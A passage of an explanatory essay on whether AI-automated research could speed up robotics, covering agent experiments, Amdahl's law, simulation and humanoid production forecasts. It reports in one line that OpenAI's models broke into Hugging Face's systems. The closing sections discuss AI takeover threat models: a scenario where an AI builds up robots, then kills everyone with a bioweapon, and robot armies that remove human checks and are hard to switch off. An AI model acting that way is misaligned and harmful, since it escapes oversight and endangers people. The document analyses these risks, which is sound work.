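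People also built the test rigs. Each of ENPIRE's eight stations has two arms, cameras and a computer, and the paper credits five people with operating the fleet. In SimEX, a person reset the scene after every real trial. ENPIRE's agents could reset their own scenes, but only after people had helped set up each task, so a laboratory that wanted robots to learn a thousand tasks would need a lot of human help or a way to automate the set-up. Equipment also wears out. During SEAR's physical practice, the rubber pads on a gripper wore through, and no agent in the study was responsible for replacing them.

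In each study, people also decided which problems were worth solving. Some agents invented their own exercises, but only with the robots and objects they were given. An agent might discover that a gripper keeps missing a thin handle and write a better grasping routine. None had to decide whether the laboratory should instead spend a year developing touch-sensitive fingertips.

The physical experiments were short as well. SEAR allowed at most 12 hours of practice per task, and ENPIRE's agents usually finished within a few hours. That is enough time to learn to insert a pin, but not to find out much about whether a joint will last a year in a factory.

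## Would automated AI research speed up robotics as much as it speeds up AI?

AI agents can already do part of a roboticist's job, so faster AI progress should bring at least some progress in robotics. How much depends on how quickly AI research is speeding up and how much of a robotics project consists of the same kind of work.

### How much AI research is automated?

Anthropic grades AI's involvement in its research on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without human involvement). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude reached AL4 for 26 percent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work and reached AL5 on none of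 it.

Anthropic produced these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for such measurements, and that AI systems may be poor judges of AI-generated work. Outside evaluators do not yet monitor these measures, but Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let them.

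The share of work that is automated, even if high, doesn't show how much faster the work goes. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that the company's typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median guess was that they produced four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

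Neither figure measures how quickly Claude itself improves. The length of task AI models can finish alone now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier, which is the nearest thing to a sustained speed-up. But developers were also using far more computing power, so it is unclear how much automation contributed. Companies can also slow down for other reasons. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that OpenAI paused some training after its models broke into the systems of the start-up Hugging Face.

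Claude is strongest when someone else has set the goal and a computer can check the result. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In a more open-ended project, Claude agents looked for ways for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

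### Faster AI on the same chips

If AI systems took over the rest of this work, progress might keep accelerating even without new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses the condition for this in terms of *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in effectiveness each time the total research effort so far doubles.

To double the software once more, researchers need to multiply their total effort by 2^(1/r). But if the researchers are themselves AI systems, the previous doubling also doubled the amount of research they can do on the same chips. Each doubling therefore takes

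2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 0.7, each takes about 35 percent longer than the last and progress gradually fades. If *r* is 3, each takes only 63 percent as long. After a first doubling of 30 days, the next would take 19 days, then 12, and the whole endless series would fit into about 81 days. In reality *r* would fall as the software approached physical limits, so the acceleration would stop at some point.

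The evidence doesn't settle which of these would happen. For image recognition, the central estimate of *r* is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought's best guess for AI software in general is between 1 and 4, which it lowers to between 0.5 and 2 because a fixed stock of chips would limit how many experiments researchers could run. Even if progress faded, it would be fast at first. With *r* at 0.7 and a first doubling that took one month, AI software would become about 30 times more effective in a little under a year.

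Forethought suggests several ways around the shortage of chips. With better algorithms, each experiment would need less computing power, so the same chips could run more of them. Researchers could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. And they could fix mistakes in an experiment before running it, or stop it as soon as the result was clear.

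AI researchers disagree about how far this would go. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. The sample is small and partly self-selected, since 182 people were invited and ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations.

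### What would carry over to robots

A robot policy is usually a neural network, and engineers train it with much the same methods as other AI models. If automated researchers found a better network design or training method, they could often try it on robots the same day. Robotics might even gain more than other fields from methods that need less data, because its biggest shortage is data.

Past progress on video games gives an idea of the possible gain. Forethought cites an analysis of Atari games in which the amount of practice an AI system needed to reach a given score halved every 10 to 18 months. At that rate, a tenfold saving takes about three to five years, or three to six months if automated researchers made such discoveries ten times as fast. That saving would cut the recordings that Holson's rule implies for a single household chore from 9,000 hours to 900. But games run inside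 computers, where researchers could test each idea cheaply, and nobody knows whether the same rate would hold for robots.

Agents can also carry lessons from one physical task to the next. After ENPIRE's agents learned to insert pins, they wrote a summary of what worked. Xiao and colleagues gave this summary, but none of the old recordings or trained policies, to agents that had to plug in a graphics chip, and those agents reached a high success rate. If such notes help with many tasks, each new skill should need fewer trials than the last.

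Automated AI research may not speed up robotics as much as it speeds up AI, because someone still has to run the robot trials. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the same problem in biology, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, whereas checking a candidate solution in mathematics or program search takes almost no time or money. Robotics lies somewhere between the two. A trial may take only a minute, but a broken gearbox can stop the work until a spare arrives. According to Inference Magazine, Google once built an "arm farm" where robots practised around the clock to collect data, but later closed it.

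Some of the ways Forethought suggests to get around the shortage of chips would also help in robotics. Automated researchers could check a robot experiment for mistakes beforehand and stop it early. But a better algorithm doesn't shorten a physical trial the way it shortens a training run, because a dropped towel, for example, takes just as long to fall whichever program controls the robot arm.

### The bottleneck formula

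Computer scientists have a formula for this situation, called Amdahl's law. Suppose that AI can speed up a share *f* of the work by a factor of *s*, and that the rest goes on at its old pace. The whole project then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Anthropic has run into the same problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces code so quickly that human review has become the constraint, which the company considers a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

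A robotics project might take 100 weeks, with 70 spent on reading, programming and analysis and 30 on physical trials. If AI did the first part 100 times faster, that part would take 0.7 weeks. The trials would still take 30, so the project would take 30.7 weeks, making it only about 3.3 times faster. Even if AI did the first part instantly, the project would still take 30 weeks. If physical trials took up only 5 of the original 100 weeks, AI that did the rest 100 times faster would make the project about 17 times faster.

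A laboratory could also buy more robots and run trials side by side. ENPIRE's agents solved the block-pushing task about 2.5 times as fast with eight robots as with one. The table shows what happens if more robots speed up the physical part by the same factor and the rest of the work still goes 100 times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Total speed-up, trials at the old pace | Total speed-up, trials 2.5 times faster |
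|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 3.3 | 7.9 |
| 95 percent | 17 | 34 |

The figure of 2.5 is only a stand-in, because it covers all of ENPIRE's research time, including the hours the agents spent thinking. It also means that eight robots were only 2.5 times as fast as one. To speed up the first project 50 times, a laboratory would have to shorten its physical trials by a factor of 23. If every eightfold increase in the number of robots kept shortening the trials by a factor of 2.5, that would take about 1,200 robots, and perhaps a very large bill for the language models that run them.

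### Looking for the real shares

The shares of 70 and 95 percent are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the true figure for robotics research as a whole. ENPIRE comes closest, because Xiao and colleagues recorded how much of the research time each robot spent running experiments. Every robot spent some of that time idle while its agent read logs, wrote code, looked for errors or waited for the language model to reply. Faster AI would remove much of this delay, so ENPIRE's research could speed up considerably before physical trials became the only limit. But those trials involved pins and blocks on a table, and a project to develop a robot for power lines would probably spend much more of its time outdoors with the equipment.

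Other sciences offer weaker evidence about the same effect. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said they had a growing backlog of untested ideas. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users. It also didn't measure how much faster the scientists' projects went.

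The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现* (2026), describes a chemistry project from October 2026 in which Google and the company Molecule.one connected an AI system to a robotic laboratory and asked it to find a valuable new reaction. The system produced an idea and a detailed plan within three days, and later planned 384 experiments in half an hour. The whole project took a month, so instant planning would have saved only about a tenth of the time.

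Better judgement would have saved more. Nearly all of the 384 experiments used two starting materials that reacted badly with each other, which neither the chemists nor the AI system had noticed. People had to analyse the products to find out what had gone wrong. In the next round, with different materials, 37 of 96 experiments succeeded. A cleverer researcher, human or artificial, may reach the same result with fewer experiments. Amdahl's law does not account for this gain because it assumes a fixed amount of physical work.

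### Moving the tests into simulation

Simulation can increase the total speed-up by replacing physical trials with computer work. If a simulator replaced half of the 30 weeks of trials in the imaginary project and ran them 100 times faster, the total speed-up would rise from 3.3 times to 6.3 times. If it replaced nine-tenths of them, the speed-up would be about 25 times.

Simulation has already replaced most or all physical trials for some skills, such as balance in Figure's humanoid and towel folding in SimEX. Automated researchers could extend this to more skills by writing better simulators. But simulation saves time only if the resulting skill works on the real robot, and two of ENPIRE's three agents failed to achieve that.

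Contact between rigid objects is the mildest of the remaining problems, because the robot can often look again and correct its movement. Soft materials are harder to simulate. A plate has only a position and an angle, but a cable or a shirt can bend at every point, and each bend affects the next. An accurate simulation is possible in principle, but it may run more slowly than the real shirt moves, and then it no longer saves time.

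Another approach is to train a neural network to learn from video how the world behaves. Google DeepMind's Genie 2, an early example trained on video games, could turn a picture into a three-dimensional world that stayed consistent for up to a minute. Inference Magazine considers it more plausible that such models could help a robot plan or make coarse movements than control its fingers. Video games contain no record of the forces on a fingertip, so a model trained on them has to infer those forces without measurements.

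Wear is the hardest to simulate. How long a joint lasts depends on dust, oil, tiny flaws in the metal and how roughly people treat the machine. Suppose a factory wants joints that survive 10,000 hours of use, or about 14 months of continuous running. A laboratory could run 100 joints for 100 hours each and collect 10,000 hours of data in about four days, but it would miss any crack that appears only after 5,000 hours. Engineers can provoke failures sooner with heavier loads or higher temperatures, but they then need evidence that the joint fails the same way in normal use.

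In Forethought's fast case, with *r* at 3, the software intelligence explosion would be over in 81 days. By then, a full endurance test started on the first day would be only a fifth complete. The resulting AI systems might be far better at predicting wear from existing measurements, but a new material would have few of them.

### Artificial skin and muscles

Some robot designers want new materials. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has a programme on robot dexterity that supports work on better touch sensors, artificial muscles and joints with fewer gearboxes. Inference Magazine uses the programme to examine how much of hardware research is thinking. The following table roughly divides the work, based on the magazine's descriptions of the projects.

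| Project | Work a computer could do | Work that needs a physical sample |
|---|---|---|
| Skin that conducts electricity in proportion to pressure | Decide where to put sensors and wires | Make the material, then press and bend it for weeks |
| Finger muscle made of layers with liquid droplets between them, which electrodes squeeze | Calculate the size and spacing of the droplets | Stack the layers and check for leaks |
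| Rubber-like muscle that contracts when current flows through it | Search for shapes that need a lower voltage | Mould each shape and measure its strength |
| Joint that uses magnets in place of a gearbox | Choose the arrangement and strength of the magnets | Build the joint and test it under load |

The magnetic joint would probably gain most from better AI. Physicists understand magnetic fields well, so a computer can compare thousands of arrangements before anyone builds one. Even here, the designer has to balance strength against weight, durability and ease of manufacture, some of which are hard to calculate.

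Skin and soft muscles depend much more on materials whose behaviour people don't yet know. An AI system could suggest promising mixtures and learn from each result, but somebody has to make the first samples before there are any results. For instance, the rubber-like muscle already contracts but needs a very high voltage. An AI system might propose a thinner layer that needs less, but somebody would have to test that layer to find out whether it tears after a thousand contractions.

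AI could shorten hardware development more by reducing the number of prototypes needed than by speeding up design. Suppose a team develops a new fingertip in 12 rounds, each with one week of design and five weeks of making and testing, for a total of 72 weeks. If AI made the design work instant, the project would still take 60 weeks. If AI also predicted the results well enough that the team needed only four rounds, the project would take 20 weeks.

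That is why Inference Magazine treats the quality of physical simulation as the deciding factor for hardware. Automated workshops could also shorten each round, but they would first need machines that can handle unfamiliar soft materials, which robots still do badly.

A three- or fourfold speed-up in robot hardware progress seems easier to defend than a 100-fold one. Progress in robot software could speed up much more if simulation or better learning can replace most physical trials.

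### Does the real world set a speed limit?

Cotra discussed this question with Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025). They talked mainly about software agents that book flights or run companies, but the same arguments apply to robots.

Narayanan thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. AI systems will have to learn many unusual cases from real tasks in real organisations, so developers must wait for those cases to occur. Cotra adds that, on this view, people may not want a system tested on them while it still makes mistakes. Narayanan also stresses the consequences of errors. A research assistant that writes a bad paragraph does little harm, but an agent that buys the wrong ticket has spent somebody's money, and a robot's mistakes can be worse still.

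Cotra suspects that AI companies could avoid most of this learning. They might train a system on games, code and simulated environments until it became good at learning in general. In her example, a system with 10 million practice runs on video games might need only 10,000 examples of a lawyer's work instead of 10 million. She also thinks that AI agents may be unreliable because they lack one or two abilities, such as noticing their own errors. Once agents had those abilities, companies might not have to remove failures one at a time. Narayanan had seen no sign that more computing power alone would make agents reliable.

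They agree about what would count as evidence. Narayanan says it would count against his view if skills learned in games carried over to open-ended tasks, or if someone built truly convincing simulations. He says the most convincing experiment would be to develop any real-world ability, such as driving a car or planning a wedding, purely or mostly in a laboratory. He would also be impressed by an agent that could do such a job reliably but too slowly and expensively to sell, since he doesn't expect high costs to last.

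Some evidence since then supports Cotra. GPT-6 Astra can operate a real robot arm that it was never trained to use, although it is slow and expensive. It also corrects some of its own mistakes, an ability she thought was missing. But it has done this only on a laboratory table, which doesn't meet Narayanan's test. Walking robots come closer to meeting it, because policies that learned to balance in simulation now control real machines.

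Other results fit Narayanan's view better. In SEAR, Opus 5's programs did far worse when moved to a different simulator, so practice in one simulator didn't prepare them well even for another. Some robots that handle objects, such as Ambi's parcel sorters and ZhaoFeng's humanoids, have also learned partly while working.

The limit is therefore likely to differ from job to job. Towel folding should speed up almost as much as AI software does, because a company can let robots ruin 10,000 towels in its own laboratory and learn from each one. A company building a robot to lift elderly patients out of bed would still have to prove that the machine almost never drops anyone, even if its learning algorithm were perfect. If regulators wanted 95 percent confidence that the robot falls short in fewer than one in 100,000 lifts, it would have to complete about 300,000 lifts without dropping a patient.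 A hundred robots that each made 20 lifts a day would need five months, and a single drop would mean many more lifts.

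## How fast could capable robots be built in large numbers?

Even if one robot design passed this test, a few thousand copies of it would do little to replace the tens of millions of people who may be needed to keep today's AI systems running. How soon companies could build millions of copies depends on how many robots they build now and how quickly they can increase production.

### Shipments and useful work

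Factories installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association. This brought the number in use to about 5 million. China installed 354,000 of the new robots, and the United States came second with about 38,500. The IFR expects 806,000 installations in 2029. At that rate of growth, annual installations would take nine or ten years to double.

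Humanoids are much rarer, but their numbers are growing faster. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* puts 2025 sales at about 7,000, counting only robots taller than 140 centimetres and intended for commercial and professional work. The research firm Counterpoint, which counts more broadly, found that over 38,000 humanoids were shipped in the first nine months of 2026, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for the full year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*. That would be about three times its total for 2025.

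Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots were shipped in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports estimates of 19,100 from the firm Smart Analytics Global, over 22,000 from Counterpoint, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese companies. The research firm IDC attributes more than 19,000 shipments to China, or 77.9 percent of the world total, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). That implies a world total of at least 24,000. Differing definitions probably explain part of the disagreement. For instance, Unitree's best-selling G1 is about 1.3 metres tall, too short for the IFR's count of full-size humanoids.

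Few of these robots do the kind of work an AI system would need. Most of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research, education or data collection. According to Counterpoint figures reported in UDN's *全球機器人上半年出貨飆增三倍 陸企包辦五強*, about 19 percent of shipments were for guiding visitors and shoppers, 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 humanoids in six months, while factories were installing roughly 300,000 industrial robots every six months.

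Smart Analytics Global gives a more optimistic figure, with industrial and commercial uses making up more than 70 percent of shipments, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The two figures may be compatible if "commercial" includes robots that greet visitors or perform for a fee.

More recent growth has also come mainly from robots that serve the public. AgiBot, the largest maker, expects to have about 1,000 robots in China's Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026. Galbot's robots have moved from trials to daily work in pharmacies. But Counterpoint still describes the use of humanoids in factories and warehouses as proof of concept, and expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. Carmakers are testing "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of humanoids in their plants, according to Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary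 general, in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*.

### What a robot costs

IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations of industrial robots at a record $16.7 billion. If that figure covers the 542,000 robots that factories installed in 2024, the average price was about $31,000. McKinsey estimates that the robot itself accounts for $20 of every $100 spent on deployment, so putting one to work would cost about $150,000 in total.

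Humanoids now cost about the same as factory arms, or less. AgiBot shipped 9,700 of them in the first half of 2026 and took in nearly $300 million, according to *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. That is about $31,000 per robot, or less if some of the money came from other products or services. At least at Unitree, the low price doesn't seem to depend on selling at a loss. The company made a profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of the year.

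A million humanoids at AgiBot's price would cost $31 billion, which large companies and governments could afford. But nobody yet sells a robot that could do most of the work these buyers would want a million robots to do.

### From earpieces to robot factories

If someone did, industry could grow in three stages, according to Davidson and Hadshar (2025) in *The Industrial Explosion*. They call their paper a rough research note and warn that they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

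Growth would begin with AI-directed human labour and no better robots at all. AI systems would watch workers through the cameras and microphones of their phones, advise each of them, and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make individual workers about twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better organisation would add a factor of three, because the best firms are about three times as productive as the average one. The manual workforce might also double as people whose office jobs had gone took up physical work. Together these give

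2 × 3 × 2 = 12,

which they round to a tenfold increase in physical output. This stage has no doubling time because the gain comes only once.

The factor of three looks optimistic. Some firms are more productive because they own better machines, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. Davidson and Hadshar partly allow for this, but a tenfold increase would still need far more steel, electricity and equipment for the workers to use.

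Once people could not work any more efficiently, robots would take over the remaining physical jobs, including building robots. Factories could reproduce the whole system together, without any single robot having to copy itself. One factory might make motors, another the machines that wind the motors, and a third the bearings for those machines. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the number of robots would initially take to double.

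Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method compares the value factories add in a year with what the factories are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about 48 percent of the worth of their buildings and equipment. At that rate, factories that made only more factories would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar reduce this to a year or less because they expect AI management to make factories two to four times as productive. But much of the value added in 2022 came from things like food and medicine, and a bakery can't switch to making lathes. The calculation also leaves out the mines and power stations that would have to grow along with the factories.

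The other method asks how soon a humanoid could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night would do three times as many hours, and expert AI control might double its output per hour. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would earn back its cost in

$100,000 / ($40,000 × 3 × 2) ≈ 0.42 years,

or five months. Davidson and Hadshar think this is too fast, because a company normally spreads the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years. If robots doubled every year, each new factory would have to pay for itself in one year, which makes its share of the robot's price ten times as large. After this and other corrections they again arrive at about a year.

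Today's robots are cheaper than this calculation assumes but much less capable. A Kuavo humanoid takes about two and a half times as long as a skilled worker to load a part. If it ran day and night at that pace, it would replace about $48,000 of labour a year, enough to repay a price of $31,000 in eight months. That may be a good deal for a factory owner who has parts to load and someone nearby to deal with failures. But an eight-month payback doesn't mean that robots could double in number every eight months, because robots that only load parts can't build another robot.

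Davidson and Hadshar's main text suggests an initial doubling time of about a year, but an appendix concludes that it is probably "on the order of a few years". Two years is easier to defend than one. By their account, solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years, although people still did much of the work.

Later doublings would take less time, because manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from other industries that robots would become twice as easy to build after every one to five doublings of production, with three as the figure for the economy as a whole. Each time this happened, the existing robots could build twice as many in the same time. If it happened every three doublings and the first doubling took a year, the first three would take three years, the next three a year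 and a half, and the next three nine months. Nine doublings would multiply the number of robots by 512 in just over five years, instead of nine years at a constant pace.

In the final stage, which is nanotechnology, very small machines would do the building. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones because they have more surface area, relative to their weight, for absorbing material. Davidson and Hadshar base their speed limit on animals with brains, because the machines would have to follow complicated instructions. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest that robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

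This is the weakest part of the argument. A rat can't build a computer chip, and the best experiments in placing atoms mechanically have not yet produced even a simple three-dimensional structure. Davidson and Hadshar also extend their cost trends until there are 100 trillion humanoids, or about 12,000 for each person alive. Their most aggressive version gives a doubling time of less than a second, so the formula must be missing something that would slow growth.

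### Eleven doublings

A society that wanted robots to replace human labour might need 100 million a year, slightly more than the number of motor vehicles the world now makes. Growing from 10,000 a year to 100 million takes about 13 doublings. That would be 13 years if output doubled yearly and under seven if it doubled every six months. The industry has already passed that starting point, though. From the 50,000 that Counterpoint expects for 2026, the number of doublings is

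log₂(100,000,000 / 50,000) ≈ 11.

| Output doubles every | Basis for the figure | Output reaches 100 million a year in about |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | An assumption, slightly faster than recent growth | 2032 |
| 7 months | Counterpoint's growth from 2025 to 2026 | 2033 |
| 12 months | Davidson and Hadshar's estimate for robots that build robots | 2037 |
| 16 months | Smart Analytics Global's forecast to 2030 | 2040 |
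| 24 months | Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars | 2048 |

The starting figure is generous because it includes robots used as dancers and museum guides. If factories and warehouses take 18 percent of the year's output, as they did in the first half, they will receive about 9,000 humanoids in 2026. Starting from that number brings the total back to 13 doublings. But a count of humanoids leaves out specialised machines, which could do much of the work.

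In their debate, Cotra asked Lee whether he would accept this kind of extrapolation if everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were as good as human ones and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing becomes quite predictable once growth has started, because costs fall by a steady amount with each doubling. But he thought repairs could still make the forecast wrong.

The number of robots at work depends on how many are built and how long they last. If companies make 100 million a year and each lasts five years, 500 million will eventually be at work. If each lasts only a week, there will never be more than about 2 million. Repairs would raise that number, but they would also require labor.

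### Gearboxes, magnets and bomber plants

Robot output can double only if the supply of parts doubles too. If a humanoid has 30 motorised joints, not counting its fingers, making 100 million a year would take 3 billion sets of motors and gearboxes. The industrial arms that factories installed in 2025 needed about 3.6 million sets, assuming six joints per arm, which is roughly a thousandth as many.

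Existing suppliers couldn't support mass production of robots just by making more of their current parts. According to Taralej's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, Elon Musk has said that nearly all the components of Tesla's Optimus are new and have no supply chain yet. Gearbox makers would need more gear-cutting machines, and the makers of those machines would need more parts, so one slow supplier could hold back the rest.

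Batteries are a smaller problem. If each robot had a two-kilowatt-hour battery, 100 million robots would need 200 million kilowatt-hours. That would be enough for about 3.3 million electric cars with 60-kilowatt-hour batteries, and people already buy several times that many electric cars a year.

Magnets could be a more serious constraint. The strongest small motors use magnets made with rare-earth metals, and China makes most of these magnets, so it could slow robot makers elsewhere by restricting exports. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* lists as an open question whether robots depend on components that only one producer can make. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that raw materials would stop growth for long, because people have usually responded to past shortages by using less, finding substitutes or improving their mines. Their argument is reasonable over decades, but opening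 a mine or redesigning a motor could still take a few years, and the forecast covers only eleven.

Factories also usually take one to two years to build, according to Davidson and Hadshar, though companies have built very ambitious ones in less than a year. If construction takes a year and output doubles yearly, a company that makes a million robots a year must already be building factories for another million. If output doubles every six months, it must be building factories for another three million, and paying for them before it knows whether anyone will buy the robots.

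Converting existing factories could save some of that time. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, with much help from car companies. Output doubled four times in four years, in a country willing to stop making cars for civilians. But car companies sometimes built new plants instead of reusing old ones. Ford began building its bomber factory at Willow Run in 1941, and took until 1944 to turn out about one aircraft an hour.

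This precedent suggests that a determined government could sustain yearly doubling for a few years. It is weaker evidence for eleven doublings in a row, because much of the early growth came from existing workers and factories. Car plants today could stamp metal and assemble robots, but few are equipped to make billions of small, precise gearboxes. An AI system good at engineering might avoid some shortages by designing robots with fewer joints or replacing humanoids with simpler machines.

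### Lunch robots and taxis

Lee expects slow growth mainly because useful robots have spread slowly before. Starship's lunch-delivery robots, for example, spread slowly even though, as far as he knows, they needed no major hardware breakthrough.

Waymo's driverless taxis show delays both in making the technology reliable and in deploying it widely. By Lee's account, the company's software handled 99 percent of situations correctly about ten years before the debate, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 percent. Waymo has since developed a working system, but Lee expects it to take years more before most taxis are driverless, because the company has to build vehicles and get permission to operate them.

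Lee estimates that going from a good humanoid prototype to mass use would take 10 to 20 years. That is compatible with fairly rapid growth, since eleven yearly doublings would take 11 years, near the bottom of his range. Someone who expects yearly doublings could therefore agree with Lee about the speed of growth but disagree about the date, because Lee doesn't think the prototype exists yet.

The obvious reply is that there was little urgency to build delivery robots. A delivery robot earns a few dollars a trip, whereas the robot in Davidson and Hadshar's calculation replaces $240,000 worth of labour a year. They expect enormous incentives to build such robots, including military competition, since a country that pulled ahead in AI and robotics might gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Cotra similarly expects strong economic pressure to expand chip production. A company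 or state facing these incentives could pay for spare factories, buy parts at ten times the normal price and keep technicians beside every robot until it became reliable.

This answers Lee's point about thin profits well, but it is less convincing about delays that money can't easily remove. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that to double the number of robots in five months, companies would have to build factories in weeks, about 50 times faster than usual. This would probably require new technology as well as money. A rich buyer would also have to wait for endurance tests, or skip them and use a large part of its output to replace robots that broke.

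Governments may also choose to slow the industry down. Taralej reports that Chinese regulators are already taking steps to limit the rush of stock market listings by humanoid makers, after Unitree's shares soared on their debut and then fell sharply. But a government that feared losing a war might act very differently, so current policy is a poor guide to what states would do if robots became decisive in war.

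### Forecasts and *AI 2027*

Market forecasters expect rapid growth, though slower than in 2026. Smart Analytics Global predicts about 60,000 humanoids for 2026 and half a million by 2030. Bank of America predicts 90,000 and 1.2 million for the same years. The bank's 2026 figure already looks too high, because by Counterpoint's count companies would have to ship 52,000 humanoids in the last three months of the year to reach it, after shipping about 16,000 in the previous three. Even 1.2 million a year would be about one-eightieth of the 100 million in the example.

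These firms are forecasting sales in an ordinary economy, without AI systems that can do all the engineering and management. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, superintelligent AI directs a rapid build-up of robots and factories in special economic zones from 2028. *AI 2027* suggests that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself in less than a year, partly because a modern car factory already makes roughly its own weight in cars in that time.

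The estimate is based on how quickly a car factory produces its own weight in cars, which is weak evidence because cars are much easier to make than the machines that make them. But it agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's figure of about a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since revised their dates for the arrival of such AI, which would change when the build-up starts but not how fast robots could multiply afterwards. In one of their scenario's two endings, the AI system waits until it has enough robots to run industry without people, then kills everyone with a biological weapon.

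## How would capable robots change the risk, and what could be done about it?

The AI system in that ending waits because it still needs human workers, who could refuse to work for it. Human rulers have the same weakness. When a group of officers seized Berlin in March 1920, central bank officials wouldn't give them money and a general strike cut off the city's electricity. The coup collapsed within days. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed soon afterwards. A ruler with capable robots, whether a person or an AI system, could do without most of these people.

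### Soldiers, strikers and off switches

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who founded the research lab Convergent Robotics to work on robot safety, call the need for soldiers' support the last check on a coup. They argue that in a sufficiently automated army, the number of people who have to agree falls from thousands to a few at the top. If each accomplice again has a 90 percent chance of cooperating and keeping quiet, the chance that all of them do so is 73 percent (0.9³) for a plot that needs three people and 4 percent for one that needs thirty.

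A robot army would be as useful to an AI system as to a general, because the AI would no longer have to deceive human soldiers or keep them loyal. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* adds that an autonomous army could reach remote islands, where people might otherwise survive a first attack.

A coup by people could also lead to a takeover by AI. A general who seizes power with robots has to trust the AI that controls them, and has few human soldiers to restrain it if it stops obeying. Developers could try to train the AI to refuse illegal orders, as a human soldier can. But an AI that can overrule its commanders is dangerous if its judgement is bad, and plotters with enough access could retrain it to obey them.

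Strikes become less effective as robots take over the work, and this may be hard to reverse. Alt and colleagues point out that owners redesign workplaces around machines, as they already have in warehouses and ports, and that people forget how to do the work or even supervise it. They compare this to how hard it is for city planners to undo decades of building for cars. A government that wanted people to run power stations again might first have to train them and rebuild the controls.

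Switching robots off is harder than switching off a data centre, because they are spread across warehouses, hospitals and homes. If a million robots stopped responding to remote commands, and each of 1,000 technicians could reach and disable 50 a day, the job would take

1,000,000 / (1,000 × 50) = 20 days.

Today's robots would run out of charge long before that, so cutting the power to their chargers would be faster. Everything else on the same lines would also lose power, and this wouldn't work if robots already guarded the power stations.

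### "A software update away"

A robot's owner may lose control of it to somebody else. Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's extinction study, examined this danger with Bonds and colleagues in a second paper, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025). They warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

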